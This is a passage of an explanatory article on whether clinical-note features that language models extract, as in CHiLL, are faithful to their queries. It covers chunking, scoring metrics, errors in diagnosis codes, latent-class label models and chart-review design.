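# Do a language model's answers about clinical notes measure what was asked? Checking the faithfulness of LLM-extracted features

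## Features made from clinical notes, and what makes one faithful

Large language models can turn the free text of a health record into variables for statistical analysis. A program gives the model a patient's notes and a question, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?", and records the answer in a column of a table. The question is called a query, and the column is called a feature. If the model has seen no labelled examples of the task, the process is called zero-shot extraction. Researchers use these features to predict outcomes, select patients for studies and estimate how diseases and treatments are associated. These uses assume that a column headed "enlarged heart" tracks whether each patient has an enlarged heart, even when a patient has an enlarged heart without the conditions that usually accompany it, such as heart failure, or has those conditions without an enlarged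 heart. A feature that meets this assumption is faithful.

An electronic health record stores laboratory values, drug orders, dates and diagnosis codes in structured fields. The rest is prose that clinicians write for one another. Many extraction studies use MIMIC, a family of public, de-identified hospital datasets from Boston. Its tables contain little or nothing about physical examinations, discharge medications or the fuller medical history, which are recorded in discharge summaries, the documents that sum up a hospital stay. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 of these summaries into tables using fixed rules and two commercial language models, at a cost of about €1,895, or 0.6 cents a summary. Human readers could not work on that scale. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz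 and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one Pennsylvania health system and found a mean of 16,826 words per patient. Half of all the text repeated earlier text about the same patient word for word.

The structured entry closest to a clinical feature is usually a diagnosis code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals assign to a stay largely for billing. In the United States, two federal agencies, CMS and NCHS, issue the coding rules in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which apply for a year from 1 October 2026. Codes are convenient, but McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, call them noisy and coarse in time, since they are assigned only at the end of an encounter. The ICD also has no code for much of what a clinician might ask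 about, such as a rounded left heart border on an X-ray.

Clinicians have their own reasons for wanting named features. The prediction tools they use most are small, such as SOFA, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, and PECARN, a rule that uses signs such as altered mental status and loss of consciousness to decide which children with a head injury need a CT scan. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) explains that clinicians prefer small models because a doctor can apply them at the bedside with mental arithmetic, and experts can audit every part and change what looks wrong. But somebody has to find the value of each predictor for each patient, often by reading the patient's notes.

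### How CHiLL turns a question into a variable

In *CHiLL* ("Crafting High-Level Latents"), McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) proposed having a language model do that reading. Their method lets an expert define a small model's predictors in ordinary language.

The expert first writes the queries. For chest X-ray reports, a radiologist on the team supplied questions for 105 features, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" and "Is there splaying of the carina?" For hospital stays, the team took the ten most common ICD codes and used each code's long description to ask whether the patient had that condition. They also wrote two questions asking whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening.

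A program then inserts the query and the text of the note into a fixed prompt and runs the model for one step. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. CHiLL makes two kinds of feature out of these probabilities. The binary value is 1 if "yes" is the most probable next token, and 0 otherwise. The continuous value is

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

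the share of "yes" in the probability that falls on either answer. The two can disagree. Suppose "yes" gets 0.30, "no" gets 0.10 and some third token, perhaps the first word of a longer reply, gets 0.35. The binary value is 0, because "yes" did not come first, while the continuous value is 0.75. A model that gave "yes" 0.003 and "no" 0.001 would also produce 0.75, although nearly all of its probability lay on tokens that answer neither way.

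To handle long notes, the team split each text into chunks of at most 512 tokens, computed the feature for each of up to four chunks and kept the highest value.

Finally, a logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). If "enlarged heart" had a weight of 0.8, the odds of the outcome would be e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as high for a patient with the value 1 as for an otherwise identical patient with the value 0. A clinician will take that as a finding about enlarged hearts, which is correct only if the column records whether each patient has one.

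Keeping the maximum across chunks means that a single "yes" chunk makes the whole note a "yes". Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" on 5% of chunks from patients without the condition. If the errors are independent, the model gets all four chunks of a four-chunk note right with probability 0.95^4 = 0.815, so the false-positive rate for the note is about 18.5%. Errors within a note are probably correlated, because clinicians repeat phrases, so the true rate should be between 5% and 18.5%. The rate rises with the length of the note, and complicated stays tend to produce long notes, so any feature will slightly reflect how complicated the stay was. The maximum works when one chunk can settle the question, such as whether a patient has a pacemaker. It works less well for "Is this patient normal?", which is also on the radiologist's list, because one unremarkable chunk should not settle that.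 This matters little for X-ray reports because they are short.

The model never receives text after the fourth chunk, which ends at 2,048 tokens. *EHRNoteQA* (2024) reports that the discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV total around 8,000 tokens per patient over an average of 2.3 admissions, or roughly 3,500 tokens each. A summary of that length would lose its last two-fifths, and final diagnoses and discharge medications are near the end. CHiLL's hospital notes came from the older MIMIC-III, for which *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) reports a median length of 1,388 and a maximum of 7,567, so the cutoff mainly affects the longer summaries. The resulting table does not distinguish a diagnosis that was cut off from one that the patient does not have.

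The limit was partly due to when CHiLL was done. It used Flan-T5-XXL, an open model that fits on a single graphics processor, because the team did not want to send patient data to an outside company or depend on a model they could not inspect. Many hospitals still run open-weight models on their own machines to keep patient data in-house, and *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) cites data governance in its choice of Llama 3.1. Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, tried 22 local models on 2,416 reports of stroke procedures and got the best results from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Other groups use commercial models. Schwethelm and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*,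 used GPT-5.4 in two sizes. Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXT-PCa*, the protocol of a prostate cancer study at a London hospital, list Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 as candidates.

The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, has grown too. Llama 3.3 accepts 128,000 tokens, which covers almost any single note. But the mean whole record in Pennsylvania would not fit in the windows of two clinical models compared in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), which hold 16,000 and 8,192 tokens. Huang and colleagues plan to cut off any text that exceeds their chosen model's window and mark where they cut it.

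CHiLL is harder to reproduce with many current models because its continuous value requires the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which those models do not provide. *From Many to Meaningful* (2026), a study of screening for kidney disease, tests GPT-4o-mini and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, chosen partly because they provide these probabilities.

### Where a feature can go wrong

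McInerney and colleagues found that their features agreed moderately with ICD codes and better with a radiologist's labels, but in the limitations section they ask, "How do we know whether predicted features are faithful to their queries?" They explain that a good correlation with codes does not show that the extracted indicator is the one the expert intended, and that this is generally hard to check. Illnesses tend to occur together, and sicker patients have more of them, so a feature that tracked heart failure, or just the severity of illness, would also correlate with a code for an enlarged heart.

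For an extracted value to describe the patient correctly, the clinician's query must express the intended concept, the model must interpret the query as the clinician meant it, the answer must match the note, and the note must match the patient. Any of these conditions can fail, and the remedy depends on which one does.

A query can fail to specify the concept it is meant to measure. Feng and colleagues point out that "smoking" can refer to current smokers, people with a history of smoking or people trying to quit, so a query about "smoking" leaves the choice to the model. When the team built a model of kidney injury after surgery, they worried that clinicians would answer the early questions differently for the same patient. By the third round, they had changed "systemic infection" to an active infection such as sepsis or one requiring therapeutic antibiotics. The yes/no format adds ambiguity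 because "no" can mean that a doctor ruled the condition out or that nobody mentioned it. Murin therefore allows a third answer, "not documented".

A model can answer a different question from the one it was asked, even when the query is clear. Huang and colleagues guard against this in their rule for diabetes. The model should return "true" for a recorded diagnosis, "false" only for an explicit denial and "null" when the notes don't mention the disease, and it should not infer diabetes from medication alone. Without that last instruction, a model could treat "Does the patient have diabetes?" as "Does the patient take metformin?" Its answers would be right for most patients but wrong for those who take metformin for another reason and for diabetics who control the disease with diet.

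The third link breaks when the answer has no basis in the note or the model misses something in it. The same protocol illustrates the first case with an invented clinic letter that does not mention lung disease. The returned data list chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as present and give as evidence the quote "long-standing COPD", which appears nowhere in the letter. In the second case, the model would miss a diagnosis in the fifth chunk of a CHiLL note.

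A clinical note can itself be inaccurate, so a model may read it correctly and still give a wrong answer about the patient. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked the copied passages in 173 notes from an intensive care unit against drug records, radiology reports and signed orders. They found at least one error in 149 of the notes (86%), most often an omission. One note still listed dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, as being stopped, although the team had restarted it. A model that answered "no" to "Is the patient on dobutamine?" would have matched the note but been wrong about the patient. In another study, *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow emergency physicians in training through 180 patient encounters. The observers could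 corroborate only 53.2% of the body systems that the physicians had recorded as examined.

*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error for one feature, the degree of narrowing in each coronary artery, which a model extracted from reports of CT scans. Radiologists who annotated the same reports chose a different category from the model's in 110 of 1,077 vessels (10.2%), nearly always a neighbouring one. In patients who went on to invasive angiography, the more reliable test, the two procedures disagreed in 476 of 1,641 vessels (29.0%) on whether there was an obstructive narrowing. A language model read the angiography reports too, so extraction errors may explain some of that 29%, but probably not much. Of 138 vessels with both a radiologist's annotation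 and an angiogram, 42 had a CT result that disagreed with the angiogram, and the model had extracted 38 of those 42 correctly from the CT report.

Whether those 38 values are faithful depends on the intended concept. They are right for a study of what radiologists report but wrong for a study of coronary disease, and no rewording of the prompt will fix that. Huang and colleagues plan to make a similar distinction. A third reviewer will sort disagreements between the model and annotators into ambiguity in the source, annotator errors and extraction errors, and only extraction errors call for a better prompt.

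### Questions that a record can settle

Only some queries have answers that a reader can check against the patient's record. For "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?", a reader can look in the X-ray report for a statement about the size of the heart. Two readers may disagree about a phrase like "borderline", but they know what to look for, and the record either contains it or does not. No such passage exists for "Is the patient at risk of death?", because the answer is a forecast. Later events do not settle it for an individual either, since a patient who recovers may still have been in great danger. One could check whether about three in ten patients with a value of 0.3 died, but that would test the forecast over a group, not the value for any one patient.

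McInerney and colleagues raise a second objection to such queries. In a model that predicts death, the answer to "Is the patient at risk of death?" will be a strong predictor because it restates the outcome. A clinician who sees it at the top of the list learns nothing about what in the record indicates that risk. They advise experts to choose features that correlate with the outcome but are distinct from it, and that are easy to verify where possible. One question on their own list, about life-threatening conditions, does not follow this advice.

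Many queries fall between these extremes, and rewording a query can move it towards one or the other. One of the radiologist's queries is for a dense opacity "that suggests the airspace filling with pus, water, or blood", which combines an observation with an interpretation. In the kidney project of Feng and colleagues, the notes all dated from before the operation, yet an early feature was the need for a blood transfusion during surgery. A later feature was major surgery, with the example of an anticipated blood loss of more than 500 mL, which an anaesthetist may have written down beforehand. The team also began its questions with "Does the note mention the patient having…", which makes them easier to check but changes the concept from the patient's condition to what the note says about it.

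Even when a query's answers can be verified, nobody will look up every value for 105 features across thousands of reports. McInerney and colleagues warn that unverified features may still influence clinicians.

### Scoring a feature against a reference

To test a verifiable feature, researchers compare the model's answers with reference values, which may come from codes or from people who have read the notes. Take 1,000 notes, 100 of which have the condition according to the reference:

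| | Reference: yes | Reference: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Model: no | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Most published scores come from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of actual cases that get a "yes" | 90/100 | 0.90 |
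| Specificity | share of non-cases that get a "no" | 855/900 | 0.95 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | share of "yes" answers that are right | 90/135 | 0.67 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV | 2 × 90/(2 × 90 + 45 + 10) | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | share of all answers that are right | 945/1,000 | 0.945 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | (0.945 − 0.792)/(1 − 0.792) | 0.74 |

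One in three of the patients whom the model marks as having the condition does not have it, even though the model's accuracy is 0.945. The condition is uncommon, so a 5% error rate among the 900 patients without it produces 45 false positives, compared with 90 true positives. In a population where only 1% have the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 0.15. Chunking can also lower the PPV. If the 5% error rate held for each of four independent chunks, there would be about 167 false positives instead of 45, and the PPV would fall from 0.67 to 0.35 at the same sensitivity.

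Accuracy can also be high for a model that ignores the notes. A model that answered "no" for all 1,000 would score 0.90. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is how often two sources would agree if each kept its own proportion of "yes" answers but assigned them to notes at random. In the table, both would answer "yes" by chance in 0.135 × 0.100 of notes and "no" in 0.865 × 0.900, for a total chance agreement of 0.792. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. It is zero for the model that always answers "no". Murin chose kappa because "not documented" was by far the most common answer in most of the study's clinical fields.

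A continuous feature needs another measure, because each cut-off between "yes" and "no" gives a different table. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. AUROC also applies to the final prediction model. When McInerney and colleagues replaced the continuous features with binary ones, the AUROC of their prediction models fell by 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the task.

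None of these scores measures faithfulness. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 100 have an enlarged heart and 100 have heart failure, including 80 who have both. A model that answered the question about enlarged hearts by looking for heart failure, and identified heart failure without error, would produce 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 20 false positives and 880 true negatives. Its F1 would be 0.80 and its kappa 0.78, both better than in the table above. But it would be wrong about all 40 patients who have only one of the conditions, and its scores would drop in a hospital where the two overlapped less. A faithful feature can also score badly if the reference is full of errors.

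Consistency is a separate property. Murin ran the same extraction task on the same notes with three wordings and two models, and measured how often the answers agreed, without comparing them to a reference. When two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. Agreement doesn't prove the answers right, because a model that infers diabetes from metformin may do so under every wording and on every run.

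Research on interpretable models also uses "faithful" to mean that an explanation matches how a model arrived at its output. McInerney, Flynn and colleagues use it this way when they compare designs for risk prediction. A logistic regression does well by this standard because its weights fully describe how it combines its inputs. If its "enlarged heart" column actually tracks heart failure rather than an enlarged heart, the weights still correctly describe how the column affects the prediction, but they don't show how the language model filled it in.

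## Agreement with diagnosis codes

Diagnosis codes are the easiest reference to obtain for an extracted feature, because hospitals have already assigned them to every stay. A researcher can compare a model's answers about heart failure with the heart failure code for thousands of patients without anyone reading a note. The meaning of the resulting score depends on how hospitals assigned the codes.

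### How a code reaches a record

After a patient leaves hospital, a coder reads the record and translates what the clinicians wrote into ICD codes. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* (Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Chacón-García and colleagues, 2026) explains that coders in Spain are trained staff who work from the discharge summary and did not see the patient. A clinician may leave a condition out of the summary because it had little to do with the reason for admission, and the coder then cannot code it. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) adds that coders work to strict schedules and must finish a minimum number of cases each day.

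Coding rules keep some true facts out of the codes. Searle and colleagues explain that coders may not make clinical inferences, so a test result that points to a disease does not justify a code unless someone has written down the diagnosis. Coders should also leave out a symptom that another coded diagnosis explains. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose displaced disc causes difficulty walking. Only the disc gets a code. A language model that answered "yes" to "Does this patient have difficulty walking?" would be right, but a comparison with the codes would count its answer as a false positive.

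A record can also contain a code for a disease the patient does not have. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, found such cases at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The record system there requires a diagnosis with each order, and there is no code for "under investigation", so some patients acquired a code for osteoporosis or an aortic aneurysm when a clinician ordered the test for it. Osteopenia, a milder loss of bone density, has no specific code, and some patients with osteopenia had the osteoporosis code instead.

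According to *From Documents to Spans* (2026), many diagnosis codes in the public MIMIC-IV dataset have no support in the discharge summaries because coders worked from the full chart, including documents that the dataset does not release. A model that answers "no" for one of these diagnoses may have read the summary correctly.

### CHiLL's comparison with codes

McInerney and colleagues tested CHiLL's features against the ten most common codes in MIMIC-III, using the notes from their 30-day readmission task. For each code they calculated the F1 of the binary feature and the AUROC of the continuous one. They plot these scores and describe them as "well above chance", though lower than those of models trained to predict codes. But a feature that tracked only the severity of illness could also beat chance.

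CHiLL suggests that noise in the codes may explain part of the shortfall, since a correct feature will disagree with a wrong code. As evidence, it cites the much higher AUROCs of its X-ray features, which were checked against 50 reports labelled by a radiologist on the team. But X-ray reports are also short and state many of the findings outright, while CHiLL discarded the end of long hospital notes. The comparison therefore cannot separate errors in the codes from errors in the extraction.

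*EHR Safari* (Boag, Oladipo and Szolovits, 2022), one of the two works they cite for noisy codes, examines how data-entry habits shape structured fields other than diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III. In 12,338 of 57,783 intensive care stays (21%), the recorded times of admission, transfer and discharge were out of order, probably because different staff filled in separate paperwork. A nurse at the hospital told the team that she recorded family meetings only in her notes and never in the structured field for them. The same group had earlier used that field to estimate patients' mistrust of their doctors. These findings show that a fact can be in the notes and missing from the tables, but they give no error rate for diagnosis codes.

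### How often codes are wrong

Searle and colleagues estimated how often diagnosis codes are missing in MIMIC-III. They ran MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms and links them to codes, on the list of discharge diagnoses that appears in 92% of the discharge summaries. They treated each diagnosis that MedCAT found without a matching assigned code as a possible missing code. Two people, one of them a qualified coder, checked up to ten of these cases for each code and judged MedCAT's suggestion correct in 87.9% of the cases they checked. For the ten most common codes, the share of missing occurrences ranged from 0 to 35%. The code for hypertension, the most common, was missing in 16% of cases, or 3,312 stays.

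This method detects only missing codes for diagnoses in the list, not false codes. It can also report an omission where there is none. For example, if the list mentions septicaemia, the program suggests the code for unspecified septicaemia, even if the coder found the exact type elsewhere in the note and used a more specific code. Longer lists had more missing codes, with a correlation of 0.50. Searle and colleagues conclude that coders miss more in complicated cases, but a longer list also gives them more diagnoses to miss.

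Other studies have checked codes against laboratory results or a full chart review. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) used laboratory results to define seven conditions, including acute kidney injury and anaemia, at a children's hospital in Toronto and two hospitals at Stanford, one for children and one for adults.

| Study | Codes tested | Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
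|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Coronado-Martín and colleagues | Type 2 diabetes, single stay | Laboratory criteria, from the whole record | 0.79 | 0.985 | 0.94 |
| Guo and colleagues | Seven conditions, single stay | Laboratory results from the stay | 0.20 (mean) | 0.98 (mean) | not given |
| Kang and colleagues | 23 chronic conditions, any time in seven years | Chart review | above 0.80 | above 0.85 | 0.90 (mean) |

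In Madrid, reviewers who did not know which codes had been assigned checked 1,568 of 4.7 million admissions. From these, Gómez-Coronado-Martín and colleagues estimate that about 226,000 admissions of people with type 2 diabetes had no code for it. They consider their estimate of the codes' sensitivity a lower bound.

Sensitivity was much lower in the study by Guo and colleagues, partly because of its reference standard. The mean includes mild abnormalities, which a doctor may never record as a diagnosis. Coding also differed greatly between hospitals. In Toronto, creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was abnormally high in 7.7% of admissions, and 0.3% had a code for acute kidney injury. At Stanford's children's hospital, the figures were 9.2% and 4.6%.

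The reported sensitivity was highest at UCLA, where Kang and colleagues counted a patient as coded if the code appeared at any visit in seven years. A diagnosis that one clinician left out could still enter the record at a later visit. Codes from a single hospital stay, which CHiLL used, are likely to omit more diagnoses. The PPVs for single conditions ranged from 0.63 for hyperthyroidism to 1.0, but they are rough because each rests on about 20 charts.

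### What a perfect extractor would score

Errors in the codes change the score of even a perfect extractor. Take 1,000 notes again, 100 of them from patients with the condition, and suppose the codes have a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.99. Then 50 of the 100 cases have the code, and so do 9 of the 900 other patients. An extractor that gave the right answer for every patient would produce this table:

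| | Code | No code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor: yes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Extractor: no | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Its precision would be 50/100 = 0.50, its recall 50/59 = 0.85 and its F1 0.63. The model in the earlier table of 1,000 notes made 55 mistakes and had an F1 of 0.77 against a correct reference. That model is the worse extractor, but it would look better to anyone who compared the two F1 scores.

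A perfect extractor's scores against diagnosis codes measure only the codes' accuracy, because its precision equals the codes' sensitivity and its recall equals their PPV. With the Madrid figures for diabetes, a perfect extractor would have a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.86.

The same extractor would also get different scores in different hospitals. Suppose it identified every admission with abnormal creatinine in the data of Guo and colleagues. Toronto had 4,553 such admissions, but only 176 had a code for kidney injury, so the extractor's precision against the codes could not exceed 0.04. At Stanford's children's hospital, with 2,266 admissions and 1,139 codes, the limit would be 0.50. A research team might conclude that its model did not work in Toronto, when differences in coding had caused the lower score.

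Codes can also make an extractor look better than it is, because coders and language models read much of the same text. If a note repeats an old, mistaken diagnosis, both may accept it. If a note gives an abnormal laboratory value but never names the disease, the coder may not code the disease and the model may answer "no".

Suppose that in the example above a model answers "yes" for 45 of the 50 patients who have the condition and a code for it, but for only 5 of the 50 who have the condition and no code. Among patients without the condition, it answers "yes" for 8 of the 9 with a false code and 5 of the other 891. The model finds only half of the patients with the condition, and its F1 against the truth is 0.61. Its F1 against the codes is 0.87, while the perfect extractor's was 0.63.

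### Missing codes or different concepts

A study of postpartum haemorrhage, severe bleeding after childbirth, shows how much the choice of reference can matter. In *Zero-shot interpretable phenotyping of postpartum hemorrhage using large language models*, Alsentzer, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023) used Flan-T5-XXL, the model behind CHiLL, to extract the type of delivery and the estimated blood loss from 271,081 Boston-area hospital discharge summaries. A rule then flagged a haemorrhage if the loss was more than 500 mL after a vaginal delivery or 1,000 mL after a caesarean, the hospitals' definition at the time.

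Experts read 300 randomly chosen notes that the method had flagged and confirmed a haemorrhage in 285, a precision (PPV) of 0.95. Of these 285 notes, 148 had no haemorrhage code according to one published list of codes, and 136 had none according to another. With codes as the reference, the method's precision would have been between 0.46 and 0.55, depending on the list and on how many of the 15 unconfirmed notes had a code.

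The method had flagged all 300 notes, so the sample cannot show how many haemorrhages it missed, including any that the codes recorded. According to the abstract, the method found 47% more patients than codes did, but 47% is roughly the share of confirmed notes that lacked a code. Under one code list, 136 confirmed notes lacked a code and 149 had one, so the method added 91% (136/149) to the coded cases in this sample.

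Patients who had lost more blood were more likely to have a diagnosis code. But even among notes with a loss of 1,000 to 1,500 mL, which meets both the old definition and the current one, fewer than half had a code. A model that answered "yes" only for very heavy bleeding might therefore agree with the codes better than one that applied the hospitals' definition correctly.

Murin compared diagnosis codes with answers from GPT-5.4 nano, the smaller of the study's two models, on 6,500 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. Agreement was good for acute kidney injury. The model flagged it in 14.4% to 16.6% of notes, depending on the wording of the prompt, and 15.4% had a code for it. Kappa was 0.77 to 0.78. The question and the code matched closely, since the prompt asked about kidney injury at any point in the stay and Murin counted the code wherever it appeared in the patient's list of diagnoses.

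Agreement was lopsided for two of the reasons for admission:

| Reason for admission | Share of notes with the code that the model flagged, P(LLM given ICD) | Share of notes the model flagged that have the code, P(ICD given LLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Fracture | 0.09 | 0.89 |

According to Murin, such differences arise because codes cover whatever matters for billing, while the model picks up what is prominent in the summary. For heart failure, the definitions in the supplement point to a more specific cause. Murin counted the code only when it was the primary diagnosis, but the main prompt told the model to list every condition that contributed to the admission and that the hospital treated. If a patient came in with pneumonia that had made her heart failure worse, the model should flag heart failure even though the primary code is for pneumonia. The model flagged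 heart failure in 3.3 times as many notes as had the code (0.96/0.29), and many of the extra flags could be correct.

The same explanation does not work for fractures. Murin again counted only primary diagnoses, and a stay whose primary diagnosis is a broken bone clearly fits the model's category, "fracture from trauma". The model should therefore have flagged at least as many notes as had the fracture code, but it flagged about a tenth as many. The larger GPT-5.4 model used this category about ten times as often, which suggests that the smaller model was failing to apply it. Murin had no human annotations, so nobody has confirmed either explanation.

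A fair comparison needs a code definition that matches the query. For "Is heart failure one of the reasons for this admission?", counting only primary diagnoses is too narrow, but counting the code in any position includes stable heart failure that had nothing to do with the admission. With either definition, some disagreement will remain even if the model answers correctly.

### Combining several imperfect signals

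Some researchers try to do without a trusted reference by combining several unreliable sources. A latent-class model treats each patient's true value as unknown. It uses how the sources agree and disagree to estimate how common the condition is and how accurate each source is.

Suppose each patient has three yes/no signals: a language model's answer, a diagnosis code, and a search of the note for the name of the disease. The seven unknowns are the prevalence of the disease and the sensitivity and specificity of each signal. The signals can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers, just enough to solve for the unknowns. With only the language model's answer and the code, there would be three numbers for five unknowns, and many solutions would fit equally well.

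The calculation depends on an assumption called conditional independence. Among patients with the same true value, an error in one signal must not make an error in another more likely. For two signals A and B, the probability that both are "yes" is then

π × Se(A) × Se(B) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp(A)) × (1 − Sp(B)),

where π is the prevalence, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Under this assumption, signals can agree more often than chance only because they both track the true value. A signal that agrees well with the others must therefore be accurate.

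If the signals share errors, the method gives wrong answers with no warning. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 notes, a language model finds 70 of the 100 cases and wrongly flags 45 other patients. The third signal is the same model's answers to a reworded prompt, and they are identical to the first set. Two imperfect sets of answers with independent errors would sometimes differ. These never do, so the latent-class model treats both as perfect and estimates the language model's sensitivity as 1.00 instead of 0.70. Only about 35 of the 115 flagged patients have a code, so it also estimates the codes' sensitivity as 0.31 instead of 0.50.

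Snorkel, a program for labelling data without manual annotation, applies a similar idea to more signals. Each signal is a rule, called a labelling function, that votes on a label or abstains. Snorkel's label model estimates each rule's accuracy from the pattern of votes and gives every note a probability for the label. Murin used it to choose between three prompts, with votes from 15 rules based on codes, a few based on text searches and 96 based on the language model's answers to the prompts.

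For acute kidney injury, this meant three votes from the language model, one from the codes and one from a text search. The rules based on codes and text searches could only vote that a condition was present, so when the label was an explicit "no", as in "the patient does not have kidney injury", all the votes came from the same language model. Murin acknowledges that the combined label is not independent of the model and that using it to score the prompts is partly circular.

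Adding more rules that read the notes does not solve this. If a clinician wrote down the wrong diagnosis, the language model, the text search and the coder can all repeat it, and the combined label will be wrong. A laboratory result is a better addition where one exists. For kidney injury, a rule based on creatinine values would not make the same reading errors as a language model. Some latent-class models allow for correlated errors between particular signals, but they have more unknowns, so they need more signals or outside information about error rates.

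### What agreement with codes can rule out

Codes are most useful for finding cases that a model misses. In Madrid, 94% of admissions coded for type 2 diabetes were of patients who had the disease. If a model answered "no" for 50 of every 100 such admissions, at most 6 of those answers could be due to false codes. The other 44 or more patients would have diabetes, and the model's answer would be wrong. Checking a few dozen of the notes would show whether the model had misread them or they did not mention the disease. The model made this kind of error in Murin's data when it failed to flag fractures.

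Low precision is much weaker evidence against a model. When codes are incomplete, an extractor that makes no mistakes can still have a precision of 0.5, as the haemorrhage study came close to showing. A researcher has to read the notes to tell how many of the model's extra cases are real.

High agreement does not show that a feature is faithful either, since an "enlarged heart" feature that tracked heart failure could still agree fairly well with the code for an enlarged heart. One could check whether the feature still distinguishes patients with an enlarged heart from those without among patients who have a heart failure code. But a coder may leave out an enlarged heart if heart failure explains it, so the codes may be least reliable for these patients. Many of CHiLL's X-ray features also have no corresponding code.

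## Expert review of the charts

Somebody has to read the notes to find out whether the extra cases a model reports are real. In a chart review, trained reviewers go through each record and assign values by written rules. They can answer questions that no diagnosis code covers and work from exactly the text the model received. But reviewing charts takes time, and reviewers make mistakes too.

### How to design a review

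Huang and colleagues plan a thorough review in the protocol for their prostate cancer study, which has no results yet. They will develop the prompt on 50 patients and then freeze it, so that nobody can tune it to the test charts. For the test, they will randomly select at least 200 patients, sampling separately from those with and without clinically significant cancer. Two clinically trained annotators will review the records independently. The team will measure the annotators' agreement with Cohen's kappa, compare the model's answers with their consensus, and calculate precision, recall and F1 for each variable.

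Random sampling lets the team apply the results to patients whose charts nobody reviewed. The second annotator shows how clearly each variable is defined. If two clinicians who follow the same rules often disagree about a variable, no model can agree with both, and the definition probably needs work. Each variable needs its own score because an average over dozens of them can hide one that the model extracts poorly.

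If a variable's F1 is below 0.80, the team will drop it, correct it by hand, or keep it and test how much the study's results depend on it. In a subset of 50 patients, a third reviewer will then recheck these variables and any case where the model and the two annotators do not all agree. This reviewer will not see the model's answers or the earlier annotations, and the reviewer's value will become the reference. Huang and colleagues note that ambiguity in the source limits the accuracy any method could reach.

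The readers need the same written definitions as the model, including Huang and colleagues' distinction between a disease the notes record as absent and one they do not mention. If the readers wrote "no" for both, the comparison would count many differences in format as errors.

Huang and colleagues plan to blind the third reviewer but don't say whether the first two will be blinded. The sample of 200 patients is also small for an uncommon condition. If 5% had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, there would be ten cases. A model that found eight of the ten and wrongly flagged two other patients would have an F1 of exactly 0.80, and one more mistake would put it below the threshold.

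### What readers found in X-ray reports and delivery notes

CHiLL's review was much smaller. One radiologist went through 50 X-ray reports and listed which of the 105 features applied to each. The same radiologist had written the queries and so knew best what they were meant to measure, which helps in judging faithfulness. But with only one reader, agreement between readers can't be measured, and any feature the radiologist forgot to list counts as absent.

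Some features had no positive case in the 50 reports, so McInerney and colleagues could not calculate an AUROC for them. The list includes rare findings such as the Hoffman-Rigler sign. A feature present in 2% of reports has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of not appearing in a random 50. If it appears once, its AUROC depends entirely on where the model ranked that one report. The published plots show the spread of scores across all features without naming individual ones, so a reader cannot look up the score for "enlarged heart".

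Alsentzer and colleagues give separate scores for the features in their study of bleeding after childbirth. An annotator with experience of obstetric notes labelled each of 1,175 discharge summaries, and a clinician then checked the labels. These are five of the 23 yes/no features:

| Feature | Notes that have it | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laceration (a tear) | 421 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
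| Retained products of conception (tissue left in the womb) | 102 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
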